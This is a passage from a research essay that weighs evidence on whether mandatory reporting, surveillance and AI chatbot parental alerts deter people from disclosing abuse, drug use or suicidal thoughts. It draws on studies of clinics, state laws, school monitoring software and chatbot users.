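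Fear was only part of the reason teenagers stayed away. A girl who was willing to risk her parents finding out still could not get the pill without their consent, so she had little reason to go. Rusterholz's *Teenagers, sex and the Brook Advisory Centres, 1964–85* describes one teenager who was deterred and another who was refused, both at clinics run by the Brook charity for young people. John had been collecting condoms from a clinic since he was 14. After the ruling he came once more, to explain that he couldn't face asking his mother, and the staff never saw him again. Jane, who was 15, let the clinic ask her mother, a committed Catholic, who refused consent. Jane later came back pregnant and wanting a second abortion. The charity opposed the ruling, so it presumably chose examples that supported its case.

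The size of the fall can still be compared with what teenagers say they would do. In the 1993 Massachusetts survey, a quarter of students said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. The English clinics lost a third of their younger patients when a parent had to be involved. The countries and the questions were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives some reason to take teenagers' answers seriously.

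Jane's pregnancy does not seem to have been part of a national rise. In a 2005 exchange of letters, *Confidential Services for Teenagers*, the economist David Paton pointed out that pregnancy rates among under-16s in England and Wales did not change in 1985. They rose among older teenagers, and among under-16s in Scotland, where the ruling did not apply. His earlier paper, *The economics of family planning and underage conceptions* (2002), suggests a possible explanation: easier access to contraception also encourages some teenagers to have sex. The British government rejected this in Hansard (2002), citing international research in which specialist services increased contraceptive use without increasing sexual activity. Another possible explanation is that some girls bought condoms in a shop.

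Rachel Jones and Heather Boonstra, the American researchers whom Paton was criticizing, replied that Britain was a poor guide to the United States. They pointed to McHenry County, Illinois, where births to young women rose relative to similar counties nearby after the county began requiring parental involvement in 1998. Paton answered that abortions among teenagers had fallen there and that the total number of pregnancies had not clearly risen. So a parental involvement rule can keep teenagers away from a clinic without measurably increasing pregnancies. The same probably wouldn't be true of abuse, because teenagers can still avoid pregnancy by buying condoms or not having sex, but an abused child has no similar way to prevent the abuse.

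### Drug use in pregnancy

American states have passed so many laws on drug use in pregnancy that researchers can compare dozens of changes. Cooper, Mullany and colleagues (2025) count at least 44 states with some law on the subject. Punitive laws make drug use in pregnancy a crime, a reason to confine the woman for treatment, or a form of child abuse. Others only require doctors to report it. If fear of a report often keeps pregnant women away from doctors, as the interviews suggest, the effects of these laws should appear in health records.

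Faherty, Kranz and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use*, studied nearly 4.6 million births in eight states to see whether laws that punish drug use in pregnancy affected how many newborns went through drug withdrawal, which usually means that the mother took opioids. They compared states before and after a new law with states that had made no change. After adjusting for differences such as insurance and unemployment, they estimated 46 cases per 10,000 births without a punitive law, 57 in the first full year after one took effect, and 60 in later years. They had expected an increase, on the theory that frightened women miss the care that would help them stop using drugs.

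Laws that only required reporting had no statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that punishment, rather than reporting, causes the harm. The best estimate for reporting laws in later years was a 13 percent increase in the odds of withdrawal, with a plausible range from a 4 percent fall to a 34 percent rise. The range for punitive laws was a rise of 17 to 51 percent, which overlaps with the first, so reporting laws could be harmless or nearly as bad. Eight states are also very few for a comparison of this kind, and Faherty and colleagues had no data on how often each state tested or punished anyone.

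Other researchers have not consistently found the same rise. *State Policies That Treat Prenatal Substance Use As Child Abuse Or Neglect* (2020), which used hospital data from 2000 to 2014, reports no evidence that such laws reduced withdrawal in newborns, but some evidence that they deterred pregnant women from drug treatment. Columbia Mailman School's *Laws Punishing Drug Use During Pregnancy Likely Worsen Health Outcomes* describes a review that covered four studies of newborn withdrawal, two of which found an increase after a punitive law and two of which found little change. None of these findings suggests that the laws achieved their presumed purpose of protecting babies from drugs.

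The effect on appointments is more direct evidence of a chill, because women choose whether to make them. Emilie Bruzelius, who also led that review, has studied whether laws that criminalize drug use in pregnancy change when women seek care. Women received less prenatal care after these laws, especially in the first three months of pregnancy, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2025). She also tested whether women gave birth outside hospitals to avoid drug tests. Columbia Mailman School's *Punitive Drug Laws May Deter Prenatal Care and Hospital-Based Delivery* describes this as the first study to do so, and says only that the laws may deter hospital births.

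A study of alcohol policies gives a reason for caution about all these comparisons. *Association of Pregnancy-Specific Alcohol Policies With Infant Morbidities and Maltreatment* found no link between infant illness or maltreatment and laws that treated drinking in pregnancy as child abuse or required a report to child protective services. But one of the two policies it did link to worse outcomes was a requirement to post warning signs where alcohol is sold. The signs might frighten a few women away from their doctor, but it seems more likely that states that require signs differ from other states in ways the researchers could not measure. The same could be true of states that punish drug use.

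The same kind of law also increases reporting. In a study of 2004 to 2018 summarized in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Prenatal Substance Use Policies and Infant Maltreatment Reports* (2022), Maclean and colleagues found that reports of infant maltreatment rose by 19 percent after states adopted punitive laws. Confirmed reports that named the mother rose by 38 percent. Laws that gave pregnant women priority for drug treatment had no such effect. Some of the increase comes from how states define maltreatment, because once a state includes drug use in pregnancy, a positive test can be enough to confirm a case. The figures cannot settle whether the increase is a success, as supporters of the laws could argue, or relabeling, as opponents could.

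### Where a duty to report found more abuse

The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from Western Australia. On January 1, 2009, the state began requiring doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse. Ben Mathews and two colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after it. Reports from these professions rose 3.7-fold, from an average of 662 a year to 2,448. Investigators also confirmed more cases. Mandate Now, a British group that campaigns for such laws, emphasizes that the increase in identified abuse was sustained, whereas a burst of publicity might have raised the numbers for only a year or two.

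The increase in confirmed cases is the more important result, because a law that only made teachers nervous would have produced many more reports but hardly any more confirmed cases. But the study had no comparison state, so it can't rule out that growing attention to sexual abuse across Australia caused the increase. It also counted what professionals did, not what children or parents told them, so a child who decided in 2010 not to confide in a teacher would not appear in the figures.

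Comparing places instead of years does not solve the problem. In one such comparison, the Australian state of Victoria, which required reporting, confirmed 989 cases of child sexual abuse, while Ireland, which did not require it at the time, confirmed 209. But 453 of Victoria's cases, more than twice the Irish total, came from people with no legal duty to report, so something other than the duty must explain much of the gap.

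*Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* (Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) uses Canadian adults' answers to a 2012 national survey about whether they had been abused as children and whether they had ever seen or talked to anyone from a child protection organization about difficulties at home. Ontario passed the first Canadian reporting law in 1965, and the other provinces followed over the next 16 years. The table gives the percentage who had been in contact with a child protection organization.

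| What respondents said about their childhood | Born by 1965 | Born after their province's law |
|---|---|---|
| Any physical abuse, sexual abuse or violence between parents | 4.1% | 15.3% |
| All three | 16.6% | 47.8% |
| Kicked, punched, choked or similar more than ten times | 11.6% | 43.9% |
| None of these | 1.1% | 2.9% |

Unlike agency records, this survey includes people whom nobody ever reported. Contact with agencies among abused children rose to nearly four times its earlier level. It should have fallen if the laws had stopped more children from speaking up than they brought to agencies' attention. But contact also more than doubled among people who described no abuse (last row), so agencies were reaching more families of every kind, and some of the growth would probably have happened without a reporting law. Older respondents may also have forgotten a social worker's visit from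 60 years earlier. Tonmyr and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the laws improved children's lives. Even among abused people born after the laws, about 85 percent had never been in contact with an agency.

### How reports can rise while people say less

The Maryland and Western Australian results could both be right about the same law, even though they seem to conflict, because the number of reports depends on both how many people tell a professional and what share of them the professional reports. Suppose 100 people a year tell a professional about abuse and professionals report 20 of them. A new law raises the share reported to 80 percent, but it also makes 40 of the 100 too afraid to tell a professional. The agency now gets 48 reports instead of 20, so the law looks successful in its statistics, which don't count the 40 people who stopped telling professionals.

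Reporting laws will therefore tend to look beneficial in studies that count reports and harmful in studies that count patients. Under the punitive laws on drug use in pregnancy, confirmed reports against mothers went up and some women seem to have put off prenatal care. The laws may have caused both changes.

The effect of a reporting duty also depends heavily on whether the professional has any way of finding out besides being told. A teacher can see a bruise or notice that a girl has become withdrawn, and a hospital can test a newborn for drugs. Frightened families can't easily hide these signs unless they keep the child out of school or the mother stays out of hospital, so a duty to report such signs can bring large gains and do only modest harm. The Maryland clinic knew what its patients had done only because they said so, and when they stopped, it had nothing to report. The companies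 that make AI assistants are mostly in the same position as the clinic, because nearly everything they know about a family is what someone in it chose to type.

### Which results deserve the most weight

The English figures are the best evidence that people stay away, because the ruling came suddenly, a court imposed it, and girls only a year or two older kept using the services almost as before. The figures' main defect is that they don't separate the effect of fear from the effect of being refused help, so a third is probably too high an estimate of how many teenagers would be deterred by a rule that still let them get help. The randomized trial with the taped doctor's appointment withheld no care, but its students only imagined the visit. Since both sources suggest deterrence, it is reasonable to believe a substantial minority of teenagers will avoid a service that may involve their parents.

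The Maryland evidence comes from a weaker design, but it is closer to the question because this is the only one of these cases in which anyone counted disclosures of abuse. They fell from 21 a year to none, which is convincing even without a sophisticated comparison. The size of that fall is a poor guide to the effect on anyone else, because these men faced prison for what they admitted, whereas Dana has committed no crime.

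The research on drug use in pregnancy covers the most states and has the best data. Its findings on missed appointments deserve more trust than its findings on sick newborns, which conflict. The evidence from Western Australia and Canada makes it hard to argue that reporting laws simply lead people to hide abuse. The homicide estimate uses the most elaborate statistics but should count for least, because Edwards could not observe many of the steps between a new duty on therapists and a murder. A small error in accounting for the crack epidemic could also produce a 5 percent effect on its own.

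## Do people tell a machine less when they think it is watched?

People probably tell a machine less when they fear something specific and serious, such as prosecution. But nobody seems to have tested what happens when chatbot users learn that the chatbot may report them. Many chatbot users interviewed had vague worries about privacy but kept confiding. This is evidence against a large effect, but those users mostly worried about leaks, advertising and how companies use their data, not about losing a child.

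### How many people confide in chatbots

Confiding in a chatbot has quickly become ordinary. The table's figures for young people come from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) and the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*. The figures for adults come from a February 2026 Pew survey, reported in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

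| Group | What they used a chatbot for | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, aged 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Pew Research Center |
| US, aged 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% | RAND |
| England and Wales, aged 13 to 17 | Mental health support in the past year | 25% | Youth Endowment Fund |
| US, all adults | Emotional support | About 1 in 10 | Pew Research Center |
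| US, aged 18 to 29 | Emotional support | About 1 in 5 | Pew Research Center |

The surveys used different questions, so the gaps between the rows don't mean much. RAND's figure is the most informative because a similar survey a year earlier found 13 percent. By November 2025, about as many young people had asked a chatbot for this kind of help as had received counseling from a mental health professional. Some had probably done both, since those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) notes that most teenagers use general-purpose assistants that nobody designed or validated for mental health support.

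Teenagers who have been involved in violence are more likely than other teenagers to confide in chatbots. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers, 38 percent of victims of serious violence and 44 percent of those who had committed it had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23 percent of the rest. These figures don't separate violence at home from violence on the street or at school.

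Parents also use AI a lot, but mostly for practical matters. In April 2026 Lurie Children's, a Chicago hospital, surveyed 1,004 American parents. MacTech's *81% of parents use AI to help with parenting tasks* (2026) reports that 81 percent used AI to help with parenting and 43 percent did so every week. The most common uses were health information, meal planning and advice about behavior. The hospital's own report, *AI and Parenting*, adds that 37 percent were hesitant to rely on AI for emotional guidance and half for advice about discipline. A third thought other parents would judge them for using AI. Dana might therefore be embarrassed to ask a chatbot for help, whatever her question.

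In the RAND survey, 63 percent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Their parents might well object, since only 18 percent of American parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center (2026). *What Parents Can See* (2026), a comparison of what parents and teenagers post about AI companions on Reddit, found that emotional support was the use parents were least likely to see. A parental alert can therefore reveal both a teenager's problem and the fact that they talked to a chatbot about it.

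### What they tell chatbots about abuse

None of these figures measures how many people told a chatbot about abuse at home or said they were afraid of hurting a child. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No AI company appears to have published a similar estimate for abuse.

There are signs that people confide in AI assistants. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports that survivors of such abuse have been telling British support services that ChatGPT referred them. They had presumably told ChatGPT something about the abuse first, and a survivor too frightened to do that would have missed the referral. Vodafone UK's *NSPCC's top 10 tips to help parents talk to their children* (2026) cites company research in which children shared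 things with chatbots that they wouldn't tell friends, parents or teachers.

Counting these disclosures would be hard even for a company with access to every chat. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) gives the example of a girl who asks for help with a volcano project and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The researchers tested six consumer chatbots with five disclosures. None of the replies met the standard that child interviewers use for a partial disclosure, and the chatbots recognized abuse only when the message was explicit and about somebody else. Five test messages are very few, but child protection researchers have long known that children tend to disclose abuse indirectly, as the girl does. If chatbots miss most of these disclosures now, a company could not easily notice a decline.

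### Why a machine is easier to tell

Researchers talked to 30 Americans aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026 for Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). Some didn't want to burden friends who had troubles of their own. Others liked getting an answer at four in the morning, or advice more detailed than their parents gave. Several said a chatbot wouldn't judge them or use their secrets against them. One young adult, who found some past experiences very hard to talk about, believed that "you can just delete a ChatGPT log" and that it couldn't really cause any harm.

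A chatbot that might alert the police would keep most of these attractions, such as answering at four in the morning and not getting tired of the subject. But people would no longer believe their secrets were safe with it, and that belief may matter most to someone with a dangerous secret.

Users of companion apps such as Replika told Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed 15 of them, that they felt safer because the companion didn't know anyone they knew. One said "there's no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". An account linked to a parent's does carry that risk.

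The best-known experiment on why people open up to machines comes from "It's only a computer", a 2014 paper by Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. They had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer, and others that a person was operating it remotely. Separately, they varied whether a computer or a person was actually in control.

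Whether participants believed a person was operating the interviewer mattered much more than whether one really was. Those who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more openly, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

The result could mean that people will confide less in an AI if they picture a company's human reviewer reading along, just as participants held back when they thought a human was in control. But Lucas's team also recorded participants' faces, and research ethics rules would normally require the team to tell them. Participants therefore probably knew that researchers could study the recording later, and they still opened up to what they thought was a computer. A listener who is present in the conversation may inhibit people more than one who might read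 it afterwards.

A 2017 study by Lucas and colleagues involved something closer to a real penalty. After a deployment in Afghanistan, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the military's official health form, which becomes part of their record, on an anonymous version of the form, and to the virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form, so a conversation that builds rapport may draw out things that a promise of anonymity doesn't. But with only 29 soldiers, the size of the difference is uncertain, and the interviewer had no power to report any of them.

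### Most users take few precautions

In the most relevant recent study of ordinary chatbot users, *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (October 2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death. Most, which the paper defines as 55 to 74 percent (12 to 15 people), took no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations.

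They knew about the risk. Some brought up privacy before the interviewer did. One pointed out that medical law binds health professionals, whereas nobody knows who sees what you type into a chatbot. People who think that way still discuss their grief and trauma with ChatGPT, so a slightly greater chance of somebody reading along seems unlikely to silence most users.

But these interviews took place in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI launched parental alerts and before police referrals were regularly in the news. The researchers asked about privacy and security in general, so participants had little reason to think about being reported to the police or a child protection agency. The sample also included only people who used chatbots for therapy or companionship, which left out anyone too wary to try.

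People who do take precautions often hide their identity but still talk about what is troubling them. The companion app users in Chiu and Foote's study discussed their health, relationships and family problems but held back full names, photos and government ID numbers. Some used false names or a separate email address. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much data. Dana could do the same and describe her night without naming herself or her son, though her account might still identify her.

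It is difficult to tell whether users like these don't mind the risk or aren't thinking about it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students did office-style tasks, such as drafting emails, with an imitation of ChatGPT. The material contained invented names, addresses and other personal details. In the first session the students concentrated on the work and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message with sensitive details in it, and they began to remove or disguise those details. The reminder changed what these students typed, but ten students handling invented details can't show how parents would behave.

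If inattention explains much of people's openness with chatbots, that openness could end suddenly. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of survey respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents objected to companies sharing them for any purpose, and found fighting terrorism no more acceptable than the other reasons. People can hold that view for years without acting on it, until a news story or a pop-up message reminds them. Some teenagers are already aware of the risk. In the Reddit posts studied for *What Parents Can See*, teenagers mentioned the lack of confidentiality when they used AI like a therapist, which parents did not bring up.

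### When the fear is legal

A study of reproductive health comes closer to Dana's situation. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who had asked a chatbot about sexual or reproductive health. Some were in states that ban abortion and some in states that allow it.

Fifteen participants were generally comfortable with or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health. They saw questions about periods, contraception or the menopause as harmless, trusted the company, or had given up worrying about their data. But 12 often felt differently about abortion questions because they feared prosecution. Of the nine who lived where abortion was legal, five had asked a chatbot about it or would do so. In states with bans, only two had asked or would ask, and six said the legal risk put them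 off. One participant thought people in those states should assume that "those data are going straight to the authorities".

So the same people, using the same products, were relaxed or guarded depending on what they thought could happen to them if they discussed a subject. In the rough formula from the start, where Dana speaks only if H > p × C, C is small for an embarrassing advertisement and very large for prison. A parent who doesn't mind data collection may still refuse to tell a chatbot something that could make her lose her children.

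The women's fears did not depend on a known case. One said nobody had yet seen the government demand chatbot records for this purpose, and she couldn't tell how a company would respond. Some women in states where abortion was legal also avoided the subject. Another participant worried that if she asked about abortion out of curiosity and later miscarried, someone might take her questions as proof that she had ended the pregnancy. Dana's message could be similarly misread in a custody dispute.

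Some participants were also afraid to ask lawful questions. One wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided not to. Fifteen of the 18 held something back from a chatbot, such as their name, age or health details, and some asked general questions instead. One of them knew she got vaguer answers as a result.

People may still disclose sensitive details when they urgently need an answer. A participant in a state where abortion was legal asked Google's Gemini when to worry about bleeding during an abortion at home, and described exactly what was happening to her. She faced less legal risk than a woman in Texas, and she needed an answer much more than someone who was just curious.

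There were only 18 interviews, and many of the women's answers about abortion were hypothetical, so the counts can't be used to estimate percentages in the population. Still, this is the best evidence about how chatbot users respond when they fear official consequences, and it agrees with the research on clinics. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, found a similar split. Some valued chatbots as a private place to talk before they had come out to anyone. Another respondent was scared that a chatbot might be "hooked up to the government" and help it track transgender people. People who are drawn to chatbots' privacy because they have a secret also have the most to lose if that privacy fails.

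When teenagers imagine someone watching, they may think of a parent rather than an official. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports what parents and experts thought of alerts from AI companions. The experts feared that constant oversight would destroy the openness that made a companion useful, and wanted alerts for suicidal thoughts or self-harm but not for ordinary sadness. The parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying. The experts' fear is plausible, given how many teenagers say they avoid doctors who might tell their parents, but the study did not test it.

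### Wikipedia, telephones and school laptops

Researchers have studied monitored computers and telephones for longer than they have studied chatbots. In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the revelations. In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2016, he reported that views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on how he measured the change. Readership had been rising before the revelations, but it then declined and had not recovered when his data ended 14 months later.

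Penney measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, and the change he found followed a sudden burst of publicity, much as a drop in confiding might follow a widely shared arrest. Interest in terrorism could have faded for other reasons, although he did not find the same change in the unrelated articles he used for comparison. Readers also lost very little by skipping an article about car bombs, whereas a frightened parent loses more by staying silent and so might accept a greater risk.

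The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker did a similar study of Google searches in 11 countries. Searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government became less common after the revelations. Outside the United States, searches on personally sensitive subjects also became less common. Those searches are closer to seeking help, since people often look up a private problem before they tell anyone about it.

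From January 2008, German law required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months. The records showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. That May, the polling firm Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people about the law. Just over half said that because of it, they would probably not use the telephone, email or a mobile to contact a drug counselor, psychotherapist or marriage counselor if they needed one. But only 11 percent said the law had already led them to avoid using these at least once.

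Opponents of data retention often quote the first figure, and opponents of the law had helped to commission the poll. The second figure is the better guide because it comes from people describing what they had done, although many of them may have had nothing sensitive to discuss in those five months. The gap between the two is a good reason to distrust any survey in which many parents say they would stop confiding in an assistant that reports them.

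Schools offer the closest comparison, because many American districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of suicide or violence. In 2021 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed high school students. Fifty-eight percent agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew someone might be monitoring them, and 80 percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. Students who hold back on a school laptop may still confide freely on their own phones, so these answers aren't evidence that they told nobody.

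Many pupils write about their troubles on school computers even though the computers are monitored. In 2025 the Seattle Times and the Associated Press described almost 3,500 documents that monitoring software had flagged in the schools of Vancouver, Washington. Pupils had written about depression, suicide, bullying and eating disorders, and some of the documents came from role-play with AI chatbots. Some pupils may have forgotten or never known that the school was watching, and others may have hoped that somebody would read what they wrote. The documents aren't enough to measure a chilling effect, because they don't show how much more the district's pupils would have written on unmonitored computers.

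### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have told one group of chatbot users, but not another, that their words might be reported to a parent, the police or a child protection agency. The closest is *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), which randomly assigned 127 Americans to either a chatbot that called itself a friendly stranger and promised to forget the conversation or one that called itself a companion and promised to remember it. Each person had two short conversations a day apart, one about hobbies and one about loneliness.

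People whose first conversation was about loneliness felt more comfortable with the chatbot that would forget, rating their comfort at 5.9 out of 7 compared with 5.2. The difference disappeared among people who had talked about hobbies the day before. The two groups gave similar ratings of their own honesty. Those talking to the chatbot that would forget wrote somewhat longer answers, 84 words compared with 71, but this could easily be due to chance. A promise to forget affected how people felt more clearly than what they wrote. But a chatbot that remembers someone is lonely is much less threatening than one that might report them.

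*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) offers a better model for measuring what people reveal. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which some might be embarrassed to admit. One group could edit the transcript afterwards, another could edit it with an AI pointing out identifying details, and a third could not edit it. The AI's suggestions led people to remove more identifying details without making their answers less relevant or clear. All three groups felt about equally in control, though they protected themselves to different degrees. An experiment on reporting should therefore examine the conversations and not rely on how private people felt.

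The simplest experiment would vary how an AI company tells users about a policy it already has. Adults who raise a family problem could see no reminder, a reminder that staff may read the chat, or one that staff may contact the police if someone is in imminent danger. Teenagers with linked accounts could see a reminder that a parent may get an alert. Every message would be true, and every group would get the same help in an emergency. The researchers would count how many people in each group left the chat, described a danger, or came back within a month, and would rate how specific the descriptions were.

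Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of parents without a reminder mention being afraid of harming a child, and the reminder cuts that to 8 percent. Researchers would need about 3,200 parents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. An experiment with about 63 people in each group, like Cox's, could reliably detect only a fall from about half to about a quarter. A company with hundreds of millions of users could enroll enough people in a few days, but a university would struggle.

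A company could even measure how often people type a message and then delete it, as Dana did. In a 2013 study, Facebook's researchers tracked 3.9 million users for 17 days and found that 71 percent had begun a post or comment and abandoned it at least once. The researchers did not store the text. Using the same method on conversations about abuse would be more troubling, because people might trust the company even less if they found out it was tracking messages they never sent.

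Counting messages would still not show why people held back. A week later, an independent team could ask participants anonymously whether they had left anything out, why, and whether they had told someone else. Answers to the last question would show how often people who held back from the assistant had confided in someone else instead.

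## What if the parent who gets the alert is the abuser?

An alert meant to save a suicidal teenager can go to the parent whose violence made him suicidal. OpenAI's published rules on parental alerts mention no exception for this. Such cases are probably not rare, because abused teenagers are much more likely than others to think about suicide. In one American survey, roughly a quarter of the students who had seriously considered suicide had also recently suffered physical abuse. But a parent may be the person best placed to keep the other three-quarters alive.

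### Following one alert

Suppose Marcus's stepfather told him to link their ChatGPT accounts, and he did. One night Marcus writes to ChatGPT that he can't stand the beatings any more and wants to die. Software flags the message, a reviewer decides he is in acute distress, and OpenAI alerts his stepfather.

The alert would tell Marcus's stepfather that Marcus had written something about suicide or self-harm, and his stepfather could guess why. It would not quote Marcus. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI promises to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. The parental controls don't let his stepfather read the conversation, but he hits the 13-year-old with a belt and could also force him to unlock his phone. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention any warning to the teenager before the alert goes out, so Marcus might not think to delete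 the chat.

The alert would also give his stepfather time to prepare. If Marcus was thinking of telling a teacher, his stepfather could threaten him first, or have an explanation ready for anyone who asked about the bruises.

The reviewers could have read what Marcus wrote about the beatings, but they couldn't have told whether it was true. They might not have known that the linked adult was the man he meant. Both people have to agree to link their accounts, but that doesn't show how the adult treats the child. Many teenagers would write about suicide without mentioning violence at home, since children tend to disclose abuse indirectly. If Marcus had done the same, a reviewer couldn't have distinguished him from a boy with a kind stepfather.

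*ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reports that OpenAI has said it will try the parents first if a minor is in distress, and will contact the authorities about imminent harm if it can't reach them. Under that rule, a violent parent who responds might keep OpenAI from contacting the authorities.

Marcus could protect himself beforehand by refusing to link the accounts, if he dares. He could also ask his mother to be the linked parent, but OpenAI allows only one at a time, so he would have to unlink his stepfather first, and OpenAI would tell his stepfather. Parents can opt out of the alerts (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*), but a teenager can stop them only by unlinking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults choose whom OpenAI alerts about them.

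All of this assumes Marcus knows how the alerts work. If he does, he will probably never mention suicide on that account. If he doesn't, he may tell ChatGPT everything and then have to face his stepfather. He might also ask ChatGPT and get a wrong answer, since it told one tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents.

### How common is this?

American child protection agencies confirmed 532,228 children as victims of abuse or neglect in 2024. One or both parents had maltreated 89 percent of them, according to the National Criminal Justice Training Center's *National Child Abuse Prevention Month* (2026). The 76.3 percent figure in the Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026), which comes from the same federal data, is the share of perpetrators who were parents.

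The 89 percent figure is high partly because of how the law defines abuse. According to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the federal definition covers what a parent or caretaker does or fails to do, so most assaults by strangers don't count. About two-thirds of the cases involved neglect, compared with 16 percent for physical abuse, and only about a quarter of the victims were aged 12 to 17. A parent who neglects a child may still respond well to an alert. The figure therefore shows that the culprit in a confirmed case is usually a parent, but it doesn't measure how often an alert would reach a violent one.

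Surveys of teenagers are more useful here because they include abuse that no agency knows about. In *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Health Conditions and Risk Behaviors*, Swedo, Pampati and colleagues analyzed a 2023 national survey of almost 18,000 high school students under 18. About 32 percent said that a parent or other adult at home had at some time hit, beaten, kicked or otherwise physically hurt them. This includes students who answered "rarely", so some may have been thinking of a smack years earlier.

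In an earlier national survey, conducted in the first half of 2021, 27 percent of students who had suffered physical abuse during the pandemic had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 7 percent of other students (Anderson, Swedo and colleagues, 2022, *Adverse Childhood Experiences During the COVID-19 Pandemic*). The table applies these percentages to 1,000 students, assuming that the same share reported abuse as in the survey's sample of 4,390.

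| Students | Number | Seriously considered suicide in the past year | Attempted suicide in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffered physical abuse during the pandemic | 118 | 50 | 32 |
| Did not | 882 | 161 | 60 |

Abused students made up about 12 percent of the sample but 24 percent of those who had seriously considered suicide (50 of 211) and about a third of those who had attempted it. The survey can't show that the abuse caused the suicidal thoughts, but whatever the cause, a company that alerts parents about suicidal teenagers will contact a disproportionate number of violent homes.

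The linked parent won't always be the violent one. If Marcus's mother receives the alert and takes his side, the alert has worked as OpenAI intended. If the linked adult were the abuser in half of these homes, for example, about one in eight alerts about suicidal thoughts would go to an abuser. The true share could be lower, because teenagers who fear a parent may refuse to link their accounts. It could also be higher, because controlling parents may insist on linking, and because the table leaves out sexual and emotional abuse. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to determine the share.

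### Exposing a teenager's sexuality or pregnancy

An alert can also endanger a teenager whose parents have never hit them, if it leads the parents to discover something they won't accept, such as that the teenager is gay. Gay, lesbian and bisexual teenagers are already at greater risk of being hurt at home. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of gay and lesbian students and 46 percent of bisexual students said an adult at home had physically hurt them, compared with 28 percent of heterosexual students. Swedo and colleagues had no data on why the adults did this, so the figures don't show that they were reacting to the student's sexuality.

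The documented cases of exposure come from school monitoring software, not AI assistants. Roughly 1,500 American school districts use one such product, Gaggle. In Vancouver, Washington, a gay teenager wrote in an online diary about struggling with homophobic parents, and the software immediately alerted school staff, according to Fortune (2025). Newsday (2025) reports that records from the same district potentially outed at least six students to school officials.

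When a school receives an alert, the parents often hear about it too. The Hechinger Report cites a Vancouver counselor who received three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. Towleroad describes a case in which school officials outed a student to their parents after Gaggle flagged LGBTQ terms.

A case in Durham, North Carolina, is the closest parallel to ChatGPT's alerts because it began with a warning about self-harm from Gaggle, the monitoring software used by the city's schools. An LGBTQ+ advocate said the warning led to a student's family finding out that the student was LGBTQ+. Another student told the school board about losing trust in teachers. The board voted to stop using Gaggle because it decided the software wasn't worth the damage it might do to students' relationships with adults.

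It is hard to say how often this happens. *AI in schools puts LGBTQ+ students at risk, new study reveals* (PinkNews, 2023) reports that 29 percent of LGBTQ+ students in a 2023 Center for Democracy and Technology survey said that they or another student had been outed. Several students may have been describing the same classmate, so the share who were outed themselves may be much lower.

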